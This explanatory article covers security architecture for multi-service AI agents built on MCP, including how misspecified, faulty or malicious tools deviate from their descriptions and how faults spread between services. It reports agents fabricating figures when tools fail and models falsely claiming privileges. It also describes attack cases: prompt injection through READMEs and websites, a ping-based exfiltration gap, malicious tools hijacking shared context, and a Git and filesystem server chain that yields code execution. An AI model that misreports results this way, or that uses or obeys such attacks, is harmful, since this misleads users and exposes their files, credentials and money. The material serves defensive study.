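# Containing misspecified or faulty tools in security architectures for multi-service AI agents

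## What is a multi-service agent, and when is one of its tools misspecified or faulty?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a user's goal by calling other software. The model itself only produces text, so it depends on tools to open a document, look up a price or send money. A tool is a function with a name, an input format, a description in ordinary language, and code that the model does not receive. A service is the program or remote system that provides one or more tools. A multi-service agent uses several services, whose authors often have no connection with one another.

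Suppose an assistant handles a small firm's bills, and its user asks it to pay a supplier's invoice for 1,000 euros from a dollar account. The assistant reads the invoice through a file service, gets the exchange rate from a rate service and pays through a payment service. The true rate is 1.10 dollars to the euro, so the correct payment is 1,100 dollars. Whether the supplier gets that amount depends on the code for these three services, which neither the user nor the model has read.

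### One tool call, step by step

The assistant's program first collects the definitions of all available tools and puts them into the model's context, the text from which the model works out its next output. The rate tool's definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_rate",
  "description": "Returns the exchange rate between two currencies",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
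    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "rate": { "type": "number" } },
    "required": ["rate"]
  }
}
```

The model picks this tool because the description fits the task, and it writes a structured request containing the name `get_rate` and the arguments `EUR` and `USD`. The request has no effect outside the model until an ordinary deterministic program reads it and contacts the service. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the interpreter. The service runs its code and returns a result. The interpreter appends the result to the context and runs the model again, and the model uses the rate to request a payment of 1,100 dollars. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final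 answer instead of another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for the Claude models, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, in which the application's own code executes the call.

The interpreter stands between the model and the services, so it is a natural place to check what the model requests. It gives much less insight into the services, because the model receives only a tool's definition and the result it returns, and the interpreter usually receives nothing more. This is why Adam and colleagues complain that agent applications today must "blindly trust" third-party documentation.

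### Hosts, clients and servers

Most of this traffic now follows a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. In July 2026 its maintainers reported that the main software kits for building on it were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs. It holds the conversation, coordinates the model, asks the user for consent and enforces any security policy. The host contains one client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. The servers provide the tools. The bill-paying assistant is therefore a host with three clients, each of which can send its server a `tools/list` request to list its tools and a `tools/call` request to use one. By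 design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The rate server, for example, receives two currency codes and does not need the supplier's name or the amount of the bill.

That separation covers only what travels through the protocol. A server can run on a distant machine or on the user's own. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that many servers on the user's machine run as sub-processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. A rate server that the assistant starts from the user's account can therefore open any file the user can, without sending the host a message. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists both attackers and bugs in legitimate servers as possible causes of irrecoverable data loss on the host machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Specification*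 (2025), the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so the people who build the applications have to.

### Misspecified, faulty and malicious tools

For security purposes, a tool's specification is all the information about the tool that the rest of the system relies on. It includes the tool's description, input and output formats, and stated effects. It also includes any security labels, which mark data by sensitivity or origin, and any contract, which states what must be true before a call and what must be true after it.

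A tool's specification is weak evidence about its code because the same people usually write both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach optional annotations to a tool, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing. In March 2026, its maintainers stressed that these are hints, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Network controls or sandboxing (running the code inside enforced limits) are better suited to providing guarantees.

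A deviation is any difference between a tool's specification and its behaviour. Deviations are common; *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 37.5% of 400 randomly drawn servers never started. The basic distinction between their causes predates AI agents. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell distinguish a system that fails because it does not comply with its specification from one that fails because the specification did not adequately describe its function.

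A *misspecified tool* has a specification that is wrong, incomplete or too vague, even if the code does exactly what its author meant. The definition of `get_rate` above, for example, leaves open which currency the rate is quoted in. An author could reasonably return euros per dollar (0.909), and the assistant would then pay the supplier about 909 dollars. A specification can also omit some of what the code does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a `write_file` tool whose description covers only writing content to a path. The code also sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a metrics module, which could be a leak for someone working on proprietary software.

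A *faulty tool* has a sound specification, but an error in its code keeps the tool from meeting it. A misplaced decimal point in the rate service is one example.

A *malicious tool* is one that somebody deliberately made or altered to deviate from its expected behavior. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a "Google Maps" server that has an innocuous description, but one of its functions builds a different network address from character codes and uses it in place of Google's.

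Faulty, misspecified and malicious tools can be impossible to tell apart from outside. Suppose the rate service returns 1.11. It may have served an old value from its cache, which is a fault. Its author may have built in an undocumented margin of just under 1%, which makes the tool misspecified. Or the author may be colluding with the supplier. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) avoids attributing malice to maintainers whose code and descriptions disagree, since ordinary documentation drift or incomplete disclosure can produce the same mismatch.

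The cause matters for blame and repair. One tool needs a better description, another needs a code fix, and a third needs removing, along with every credential it has touched. But the cause often matters little for containment, because a barrier that keeps the rate service away from the user's files works the same way whether the service tries to open them through carelessness or by design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, sets the aim of preventing prohibited actions "regardless of their cause".

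A check that catches most accidental errors may not stop a malicious author, who can look for gaps in it. For example, if the host rejects any rate more than 5% away from yesterday's, it will catch most misplaced decimal points, but a malicious author who knows about the check can stay within the 5%.

### Three deviations in the rate service

Three deviations are enough to show most of what can go wrong with the assistant's payment.

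| Behaviour of the rate service | Payment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns 1.10 | $1,100 | Correct |
| Returns 11.0 (a decimal slip) | $11,000 | Overpayment of $9,900 |
| Returns 1.11 (a plausible error) | $1,110 | Overpayment of $10 |
| Returns 1.10, and reads files it has no need of | $1,100 | Payment correct, private data exposed to the service |

The format check doesn't catch this error because the schema for `get_rate` requires a number, and 11.0 and 1.11 are both numbers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a server that declares an output schema must return results that conform to it, and that clients should verify that they do.

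The same document recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps with some faults more than others. A user who sees a request to pay 11,000 dollars on a 1,000-euro invoice will probably stop it, but hardly anyone would question 1,110 dollars, because the exchange rate could easily have been at that level that week. The user is never asked to approve the file access, because it is not a tool call. The rate service opens the files itself while answering a request that the user had good reason to allow.

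The harms differ in kind as well as in size. In the vocabulary of Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the wrong rates damage integrity and the file access damages confidentiality. (A server that never starts damages availability, which is at least easy to notice.)

### What a guarantee assumes

Designers of secure agents like to prove things about them, and the proofs usually carry a condition about the tools. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the sets of behaviour that the specifications of n tools allow, and let b₁, …, bₙ be what the tools actually do in a given run. The guarantee then has the form

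**if bᵢ ∈ Sᵢ for every i, then P**

where P is some property of the whole system. Let P be "no more than 1,150 dollars leaves the account for this invoice". The argument for it might run as follows: the file tool returns the amount on the invoice, the rate tool returns the market rate, the host multiplies the two correctly, and the payment tool transfers the sum it receives and nothing more. With a market rate of 1.10, P follows.

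If the rate service returns 11.0, the condition is false, and so is P, since 11,000 dollars goes out. If it returns 1.11, the condition is also false, but the payment is 1,110 dollars and P still holds, though nothing in the proof accounts for it. A deviation removes the reason for believing P, but P may still be true. The same applies to the file access and the property "the contents of the user's files never leave the machine". If the rate service reads the files and discards what it read, the property still holds, but nobody can derive it from the specifications any longer.

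Even a large number of logged deviations may have harmed no one, so a long run without harm does not prove that the tools worked correctly.

Vague specifications undermine the argument at another point. If the rate tool's specification requires only a positive number, 11.0 is permitted and there is no deviation to find. The account still loses 11,000 dollars even though every tool conforms, so the specification is too weak to support the proof.

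A guarantee is stronger when it depends on fewer tools. If the host blocks any request to pay more than 1,150 dollars for this invoice, P no longer depends on the rate service. It still depends on the payment service transferring the requested sum exactly once.

### Which components have to work

A guarantee's *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means relied upon, which is a liability, so designers try to keep the set small. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms and the security policy in this set, but not the model. Tools generally stay outside it too, except for any parts that enforcement needs, although designers of agent systems do not all agree on this.

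The *reference monitor* is also inside. It is the component that checks every security-relevant request against the policy, and nothing can bypass it. An interpreter that inspects each tool call is a good monitor for tool calls, but it can't detect a local rate server opening a file, so another checkpoint, probably in the operating system, has to check file access. Several checkpoints can serve as one monitor if together they check every security-relevant request.

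A monitor that enforces its policy perfectly can still allow harm if the policy has a gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`. An attacker who had planted instructions in a code file could use the network lookup that `ping` triggers to send secrets out.

Three more terms describe how to restrict a service. *Isolation* means running a component so that it can affect others only through channels that a trusted part controls. A *permission* is an enforced grant of access to a particular resource or action. *Least privilege* means that each component should hold only the permissions its task requires. Android applies this principle by keeping third-party apps out of other apps' parts of the file system.

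Under least privilege, the assistant's file service would have read access to the invoice folder, its payment service would have the credentials for one account, and its rate service would have a connection to its source of market data but no access to files. If isolation enforces those limits, the rate service's attempt to read the user's documents fails. These limits would not block the two wrong rates, because the rate service is allowed to return numbers.

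## How often do tools do something other than what they say?

A security guarantee that holds only if every tool follows its specification is of little use if tools often don't. For MCP servers with public source code, researchers can estimate how often this happens by comparing the code with the tool's description or by running the tool and observing what it does. Two studies from 2026, one using each method, found problems in about a tenth of the tools they collected.

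### Comparing descriptions with code

Yutao Shi, Xiaohan Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University did the reading in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, from June 2026. Their definition has two parts. Let F be the function that a tool's description conveys and F′ the function that its code performs. Let E be the effects on the surrounding system that the description discloses and E′ the effects that the code actually has. The tool is inconsistent if

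**F ≠ F′, or E′ ⊈ E**

where E′ ⊈ E means that the code has at least one effect missing from the description. "Description" here includes the tool's name and input format, since the model sees those too.

The first condition is stricter than the second. The function has to match the description exactly, so a tool that does less than described is inconsistent. The effects only have to stay within the disclosed ones, so a tool still meets the second condition if its description lists writing a log file as a possible effect and it never writes one.

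Shi and colleagues divide mismatched functions into four subtypes and undeclared side effects into three, and illustrate all seven with variations on one file-search tool.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
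| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the search folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

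In the last three rows, the search results are correct, so a user who looks only at the output has no reason to suspect anything. The subtypes are less distinct than they appear in the table. For example, a tool that quietly searches cloud storage also sends the query to a remote server, so it could count as an undeclared function or a data leak.

### How the checker reaches a verdict

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that applies this definition at scale. It searches a server's Python code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. For each tool, it collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions.

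DCIChecker then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts, a direct one to check whether the code and description are consistent and a reverse one to check whether they are inconsistent. If both answers carry the same label, down to the subtype, DCIChecker accepts that label. If they differ, DCIChecker sends the model a third prompt containing the reasoning from both answers, with instructions to decide between them and ignore trivial discrepancies.

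The procedure uses both a direct and a reverse prompt because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the direct prompt alone caught only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The reverse prompt alone caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure, which needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools, caught 97.5% of the inconsistent ones, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

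### One tool in ten, one server in three

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of them (9.93%) as inconsistent. This slightly understates the rate, because 2,170 of the tools had no description to check. Among the other 17,030, the rate was 11.2%. DCIChecker found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers (35%).

The risk grows quickly when an agent depends on several tools. If the bill-paying assistant drew its three tools at random from the 17,030, the chance that at least one was inconsistent would be about 30% (1 − 0.888³). But nobody picks tools at random, and 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools each, about 8% of all servers, accounted for 60% of the cases. A firm that avoided those servers would be much less likely than average to pick an inconsistent tool.

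The published rate is probably a bit low. Researchers hand-labelled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed inconsistencies in the second. But in the full collection, DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If 2.5% of the tools it passed there were also inconsistent, it missed nearly 400, and the true rate among tools with descriptions is around 13%. It would then have caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools in the full collection, compared with 97.5% in the hand-labelled sample. These estimates rest on only five missed cases, so the margin of error is wide.

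Mismatches are most likely to go undetected when the tool's description is vague. In a separate test on 280 artificially mismatched tools, DCIChecker missed 17, and 14 of those had ambiguous descriptions. The `get_rate` definition has this kind of weakness because it doesn't state the currency, and such weaknesses seem to be common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) surveyed 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,093 lack descriptions of return values and 3,449 give a wrong meaning for a parameter.

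Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects 24.8%. That 24.8% is roughly 470 tools, under 3% of those with descriptions, but it leaves out side effects that accompany a mismatched function because each tool was assigned to one main subtype. The largest single group, at 35.4% of cases, was overclaiming, which usually results in a failed task, not a security problem.

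A missing function can do much more harm when it is a safeguard. One tool in the collection submits orders to a financial exchange called MAX. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order at a confirmation prompt before it is executed, but the code submits the order immediately. A developer who believed the description might well leave out a confirmation step in the host. Another tool is described as converting a *local* PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. If the assistant's file service did the same, every supplier's invoice would leave the machine.

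The study's methods limit how widely the 10% figure applies. The result depends on how one language model interprets tool descriptions. Deterministic code analysis avoids that dependence but has trouble interpreting ordinary prose. The method also needs source code, so outsiders can't use it on a payment service that runs on a bank's own computers. The researchers applied it only to Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. DCIChecker also never runs a tool, so it would pass a rate service whose code fetches a rate as described but from an out-of-date source.

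### Running the tools

Some deviations appear only when a tool receives unusual input. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) looked for these by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzers normally check for crashes, but a file tool that is supposed to stay inside one folder can read a password file elsewhere without crashing.

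Their program, also called ToFu, derives the expected behavior from the tool's description instead. A file path argument needs different tests from a web address argument, even if the input format lists both as plain text. A language model picks checks from a stock of 74 and helps write the first test inputs. ToFu then varies the inputs without the model, typically for 60 seconds per tool, and ordinary code decides whether a check has failed. For Python tools, ToFu can record which files the tool opened and which addresses it contacted. For JavaScript tools, it mostly relies on whether the tool accepted an input that it should have rejected.

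ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, threw out 103 that were not vulnerabilities and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs, which affect 343 tools on 118 of the 273 servers tested (43%).

The 253 are a mixed bag. In 115 of them, the tool returns hostile text from its input without making it harmless first, and in 58 an attacker can insert forged lines into a log. Few tool descriptions mention either matter, so these are arguably lapses from good practice more than breaches of a specification. The 64 path traversals, in which a tool reaches files outside its permitted folder, are closer to what an agent's designer has to worry about. So are seven cases where a tool can be steered to forbidden network addresses, five data leaks and three cases of command injection, where input ends up running as a system command. (The last bug is a leftover temporary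 file.)

Hostile input is a realistic worry because the model fills in a tool's arguments from whatever it has read. For example, a file path printed on a supplier's invoice could become an argument to the file service. Ananto and colleagues also demonstrated a cruder attack on six agent frameworks. They asked the model to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the framework executed it.

The share of affected tools among those that worked is probably above 20%, because one full pass of ToFu executed only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools on these servers. Dividing 343 by all 3,405 gives about 10%. This matches the description study only by coincidence, since the two studies count different things and many of the 3,405 tools never ran.

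The sample is also unusual. From 13,875 listings, the researchers kept only servers that had at least ten stars on GitHub, were written in Python or JavaScript, and could complete a call in the test environment. Many dropped out because they needed a password or an outside system. Payment services almost always need both, so the study provides little evidence about the assistant's payment service. For the servers it covered, the count is more likely too low than too high. Three repeat runs each produced around 430 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three.

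Four servers damaged the test machine itself. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another shut down terminal sessions it did not own. The tools had received deliberately awkward input, but nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

### Parameters missing from the documentation

A server can also accept inputs that its documentation does not list. Suppose the payment service documents two parameters, the payee and the amount, but its code also accepts a third that skips the fraud check. Anyone who reviews only the documented interface will conclude that an agent cannot skip the check.

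*HALLPERM* (2026), a benchmark by Alam, Ahad and colleagues, defines the gap between a tool's documented and actual input formats as the set of parameters that appear only in the actual one. The researchers wrote six imaginary tools, five of them with risky hidden parameters. For example, the documented format of a code-running tool has only a field for the code, but the actual format also has a switch that turns off the sandbox. They then gave 16 language models tasks that seemed to require the hidden parameters, such as running code outside the sandbox, and checked whether the models guessed them.

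A risky hidden parameter appeared in only 0.78% of the 768 test cases, or about six calls. But in 65.95% of cases, the model's accompanying text claimed a privilege that the call did not use, such as running code outside the sandbox. An explicit instruction to use only documented parameters reduced the rate of hidden parameters from 0.93% to 0.60%, but it did not reduce the false claims, which rose from 64.6% to 67.3%.

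The low figure is mildly reassuring, and a host can improve on it by rejecting any argument that the documented format does not list, though this does not stop a server from acting on a hidden option by itself. The high figure deserves more suspicion because the prompts asked for forbidden things, and in half the runs the model was told to try its best even if the tool lacked the capability. A keyword filter and a second language model determined what counted as a claim, and their score of 100% for the code-running tool seems too uniform to trust. Neither figure shows how many real servers have hidden parameters, because no real servers were tested.

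### When the parties disagree about the specification

Every count so far depends on someone's judgment of what a tool is supposed to do. Ananto and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared ToFu with another scanner, VIPER-MCP. VIPER-MCP had recorded a successful exploit after sending a command to read the password file through a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's automation language. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and did not flag it, because the tool's documented purpose is to run the caller's code.

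In April 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over the same kind of question, this time about a part of MCP itself. A host can start a server on the local machine by running a command from its configuration, such as `python myapp.py`, and then exchange messages with it through standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. MCP's official software kits pass the command to the operating system without checking that it will start an MCP server. If it starts something else, the host gets an error message, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* explains that the command has already run by then.

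So if an application lets outsiders fill in the command, they can run anything they like on its machine. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security describes running commands this way on six live platforms. It calls the flaw a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP and attributes it to a design decision that every developer who uses the official kits unknowingly inherits.

They argue for changing the kits mostly because tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find the danger alone, while a single change in the kits would protect all of them. "Developers are not security engineers," they told ITPro for *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. OX Security suggested two options to Anthropic. Developers could define the allowed commands in advance, so that a user's input could only choose among them, or they could have to set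 an option whose name makes it obvious that arbitrary commands will run.

Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It considered developers responsible for cleaning up any untrusted input they pass on. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues more broadly that a malicious local server can already execute code "by virtue of being run", so the kit has no boundary to defend at that point, and anyone who wants one has to add isolation. ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX's research is real but points out that developer tools have run commands from configuration files for years, such as when someone opens a folder in a code editor or installs a library with a package manager.

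Anthropic's argument works well for a developer who types a command into a configuration file on their own laptop, but less well on a hosted platform, where the command may come from someone the machine's owner doesn't know. Even on a laptop, the user may not have a chance to refuse. OX Security reports that Windsurf, an AI code editor, could pick up a malicious instruction from a website, add a new server to its own configuration without showing the user the change, and run the command immediately.

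OX's own research shows a weakness in its remedy too. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had already restricted users to a short list of commands, but the researchers got round the restriction in one step by using an option of a permitted command. OX Security treats this as proof that improvised filters fail, but a list built into the official kits would fail in the same way unless it fixed the arguments as well as the commands.

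The headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are weaker evidence than the six platforms and the ten or more high-severity vulnerabilities that OX reported in individual products. A download is dangerous only if the application built on it lets untrusted input reach the command, and OX has shown this for far fewer systems. OX also sells products that detect this pattern.

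The two sides agree almost completely about what the code does but disagree about what the specification allows. If the stdio interface is a way to run a command, then running any command conforms to the specification, which is too weak to support a proof. If it is a way to start MCP servers, the official kits break their specification whenever they run a command that does something else. The designer of the bill-paying assistant can avoid depending on either reading by fixing the three launch commands in advance and making sure nothing the model reads or writes can change them.

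## How does a fault in one service reach the others?

The assistant's three services never exchange messages directly, but a misplaced decimal point in the rate service still changes what the payment service does. The services share data, the model's context, often a machine and sometimes a login, and a fault can spread through any of these.

| Route | Example | What is lost | Attacker needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
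| 1. Output used as input | A rate of 11.0 sets the size of the payment | Mostly integrity | No |
| 2. Shared model context | An enormous reply from the rate service crowds out the invoice | Any of the three | No, but an attacker can do far more |
| 3. Shared machine | The rate service reads or overwrites an invoice | Any of the three | No |
| 4. Shared credentials or cached authorisation | A second program pays bills through a login that the assistant opened | Integrity and confidentiality, sometimes availability | No, a mistaken caller is enough |

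Ordinary faults are common enough to spread often by all four routes. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 confirmed fault reports into 27 kinds, and the 55 server developers in its survey had encountered an average of 20 of these kinds.

### A wrong output becomes another tool's input

When a rate of 11.0 leads the model to request a payment of 11,000 dollars, the payment service transfers that amount, as its specification requires.

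The model could stop the error by noticing it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often this happens by running six models on 24 multi-step tasks and inserting one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but the wrong values in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly. Giving two of the models an extra instruction to check every result barely changed detection.

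A rate of 1.11 is less than 1% off, so models would presumably miss it more often than they missed the errors in this experiment. A rate of 11.0 should be easier to catch.

Incomplete data is another fault that looks like success. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tools that worked on real files and databases, then injected faults into 2,100 runs. When a tool returned only part of its data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received half the rows. When the operating system refused access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended with a false answer, and in 78.1% the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Partial or malformed data arrived without an error, and in 91% of those runs the agents repeated the faulty call once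 at most.

A monitoring program that combined a stronger model with checks in ordinary code cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all fault types. The code checks compare the agent's answer with what the tools returned, which helps catch invented figures. They would still pass a wrong figure that came from a tool, such as the 11.0 that the rate tool returned.

To estimate how much a single early error matters, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared 1,085 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the test program replaced an argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and the agent carried on with the output. Wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was 44.7 percentage points among pairs where the altered call ran without errors, which is probably closer to what happens in a well-built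 agent. (The high starting figure owes a lot to the test setup, which did not show the models the tools' parameter formats.)

None of these three studies used the strongest models available when it was published, so today's best agents may well catch more errors. But no model, however capable, can detect that 1.11 is wrong if the rate service is its only source for the rate.

The damage also depends on what the agent does with the wrong value. In Kraishan's tasks, a wrong value hardly changed the final state of files, bookings and accounts, because agents often only reported what they had read. The assistant, by contrast, uses its wrong value in a payment.

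### A description or output changes later decisions

Every tool's description and results enter the same model context, so a tool can influence calls that use none of its data. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that are reasonable on their own can interfere with each other. Its survey of 1,470 servers found one tool whose replies averaged 557,766 tokens (words or parts of words), more than GPT-5's context limit of 400,000. If the rate service returned replies that long, the assistant might lose track of the invoice or stop altogether.

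The survey also found name clashes among 775 tools, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search". Some hosts add a prefix to each name, while others raise an error and leave the developer to resolve the clash.

Microsoft also found that servers often failed to flag their errors. A language model classified 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag as containing an error message. The agent's model can read the message, but a host that checks only the flag will treat the call as a success.

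Data can also leak through the context. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents with eight servers, including ones for files, Git and web requests. With GPT-5.4, unsafe rates ranged from 19.0% to 26.7% in three risky environments, whose Git histories included credential changes, and were zero in benign environments. The equivalent in the bill-paying assistant would be a bank password from one of the user's files appearing in a request to the rate service.

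A malicious tool can exploit the shared context. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) tested 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents. For each one, the researchers added a malicious tool to the same agent and checked whether the model would call it just before or after the real one. The model did so for 50 of the 66 tools. The malicious tool could then harvest information associated with 48 of them and pollute the inputs or results of 45.

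One success in five attempts was enough to count, which is a generous threshold. But for at least half of the 50 tools, the model called the malicious tool every time in the tests where the malicious tool was meant to run first. The sample excludes tools that needed a paid account or complicated setup, so few of those tested resemble a payment service.

The malicious tool did not need access to the other tool's code or process, and the attack also worked against IsolateGPT, a system that runs tools separately. More capable models did not offer protection either. When the malicious tool was meant to run first, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded in 75.2% of attempts with GPT-4o and 25.9% with the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to follow how the tools were supposed to work together.

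A fault can affect an agent's work after the task ends. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* that an agent's outputs can later become its inputs. If the assistant saves a faulty exchange rate, such as "1 euro = 11 dollars", in its notes, next month's payment can be wrong even after somebody has repaired the rate service.

### Services share a machine

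Services on the user's own machine normally run with the user's privileges, so they can affect each other without going through the model. According to *My Credentials, Please* (2026), the host's approval prompt typically doesn't limit which files a server process can open, and neither does running each server as a separate process.

The rate service could therefore overwrite an invoice before the file service reads it. The file service would then return the wrong amount, even though it read the file correctly.

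Local MCP servers inherit environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to the programs it starts (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Some servers rely on these variables for authentication (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025). If the payment service's key is in the user's environment when the assistant starts, the rate service may receive a copy unless the host filters what it passes on. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running servers in containers that inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host.

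Services can also interfere with each other's processes. One server in the fuzzing study closed terminal sessions it did not own. On a shared machine, the same mistake could stop another service in the middle of a payment.

### The Git server and the filesystem server

Two limited tools can also become powerful in combination if they share a file system. Anthropic's reference Git server lets a model use Git, a program that records versions of the files in a folder, called a repository. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, describes three flaws in that server.

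The first was unrestricted repository creation. One tool could turn any folder the server could access into a repository, which opened the folder to the server's other tools. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, the maintainers removed this tool in September, in version 2025.9.25.

The server also failed to enforce a setting that was supposed to confine it to one repository. An owner could apply the setting when starting the server, but the server never compared the paths in later calls with it. Anyone who reviewed only the configuration would have wrongly believed that the server was confined to that repository.

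The third flaw was that two tools passed text from the model to Git's command line without sanitising it, so Git could interpret the text as an option instead of the name of a version. A tool for comparing versions could therefore overwrite a file. Version 2025.12.18 fixed this flaw and the path check.

On its own, the Git server could expose or destroy files. Combined with something that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server, it also let the researchers run code of their choice, which neither server could do alone. Git keeps settings inside each repository, and some of them name commands for Git to run. The Git server could create a repository in a folder where the filesystem server was allowed to write, and the filesystem server could then add settings that named the researchers' commands.

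The filesystem server wrote files only where it had permission, so checking it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the Git server, but its severity depended on what else the user had installed, which is why Cyata recommends auditing which servers run together. A severity score for a single flaw reflects little of this dependence. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the public record for the path-check flaw, rates it as medium, at 6.4 out of 10.

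An attacker could plant instructions in text the assistant would read, such as a project's README file, without having access to the machine. This technique is called prompt injection. The defective path check could also cause harm without an attacker, since a model that confused two projects could change the wrong one.

The fixes took nearly six months. Cyata first reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as merely informative the next day. Anthropic reopened the report in July, after the researchers sent stronger findings, and accepted it in September. The vulnerability records followed on 17 December. Soon afterwards, another path flaw surfaced in the tool for adding files to a repository, which accepted files from outside the repository. GitLab warns that the agent could then have uploaded sensitive files along with its work. Version 2026.1.14 fixed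 this flaw.

### Services share credentials or a cached login

Services can also affect each other through shared accounts. If the file and rate services draw on the same paid account, a rate service stuck in a loop can use up the quota and leave the assistant unable to open an invoice. If someone has to cancel a leaked key, every service that uses it stops working.

If the payment service logs in to the bank once and then accepts requests from anybody, the bank sees only the service's credentials and can't tell whether a request began with the assistant or with another program. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. It can cause harm even if no one steals a password. For example, a second agent that somebody is testing with dummy invoices could pay them with real money if it connected to the payment service by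 mistake.

The researchers built a program that looks for authorisation checks in source code. It traces the possible paths from the point where a tool request starts to run to sensitive operations, such as opening files or running commands, and looks for a check on each path. If a check's effect is unclear from the code, the program starts the server and tries the call. In the researchers' own evaluation, it detected 92.3% of authorisation checks in Python projects and 90.1% in JavaScript ones. Missed checks probably inflate the count of insecure servers a little, since they make a safe server look unsafe.

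It flagged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure. The study lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, so about 53% of the classified servers were flagged.

However, adding up the breakdown gives only 242 servers, about 4% of the total, that log in once and then reuse that authorisation for every caller. The breakdown also includes 1,279 servers with no check at all and 1,639 that check at run time but incompletely or inconsistently, with some servers in more than one group. The 46.4% therefore measures weak authorisation in general and is a poor estimate of how often one caller inherits another's login.

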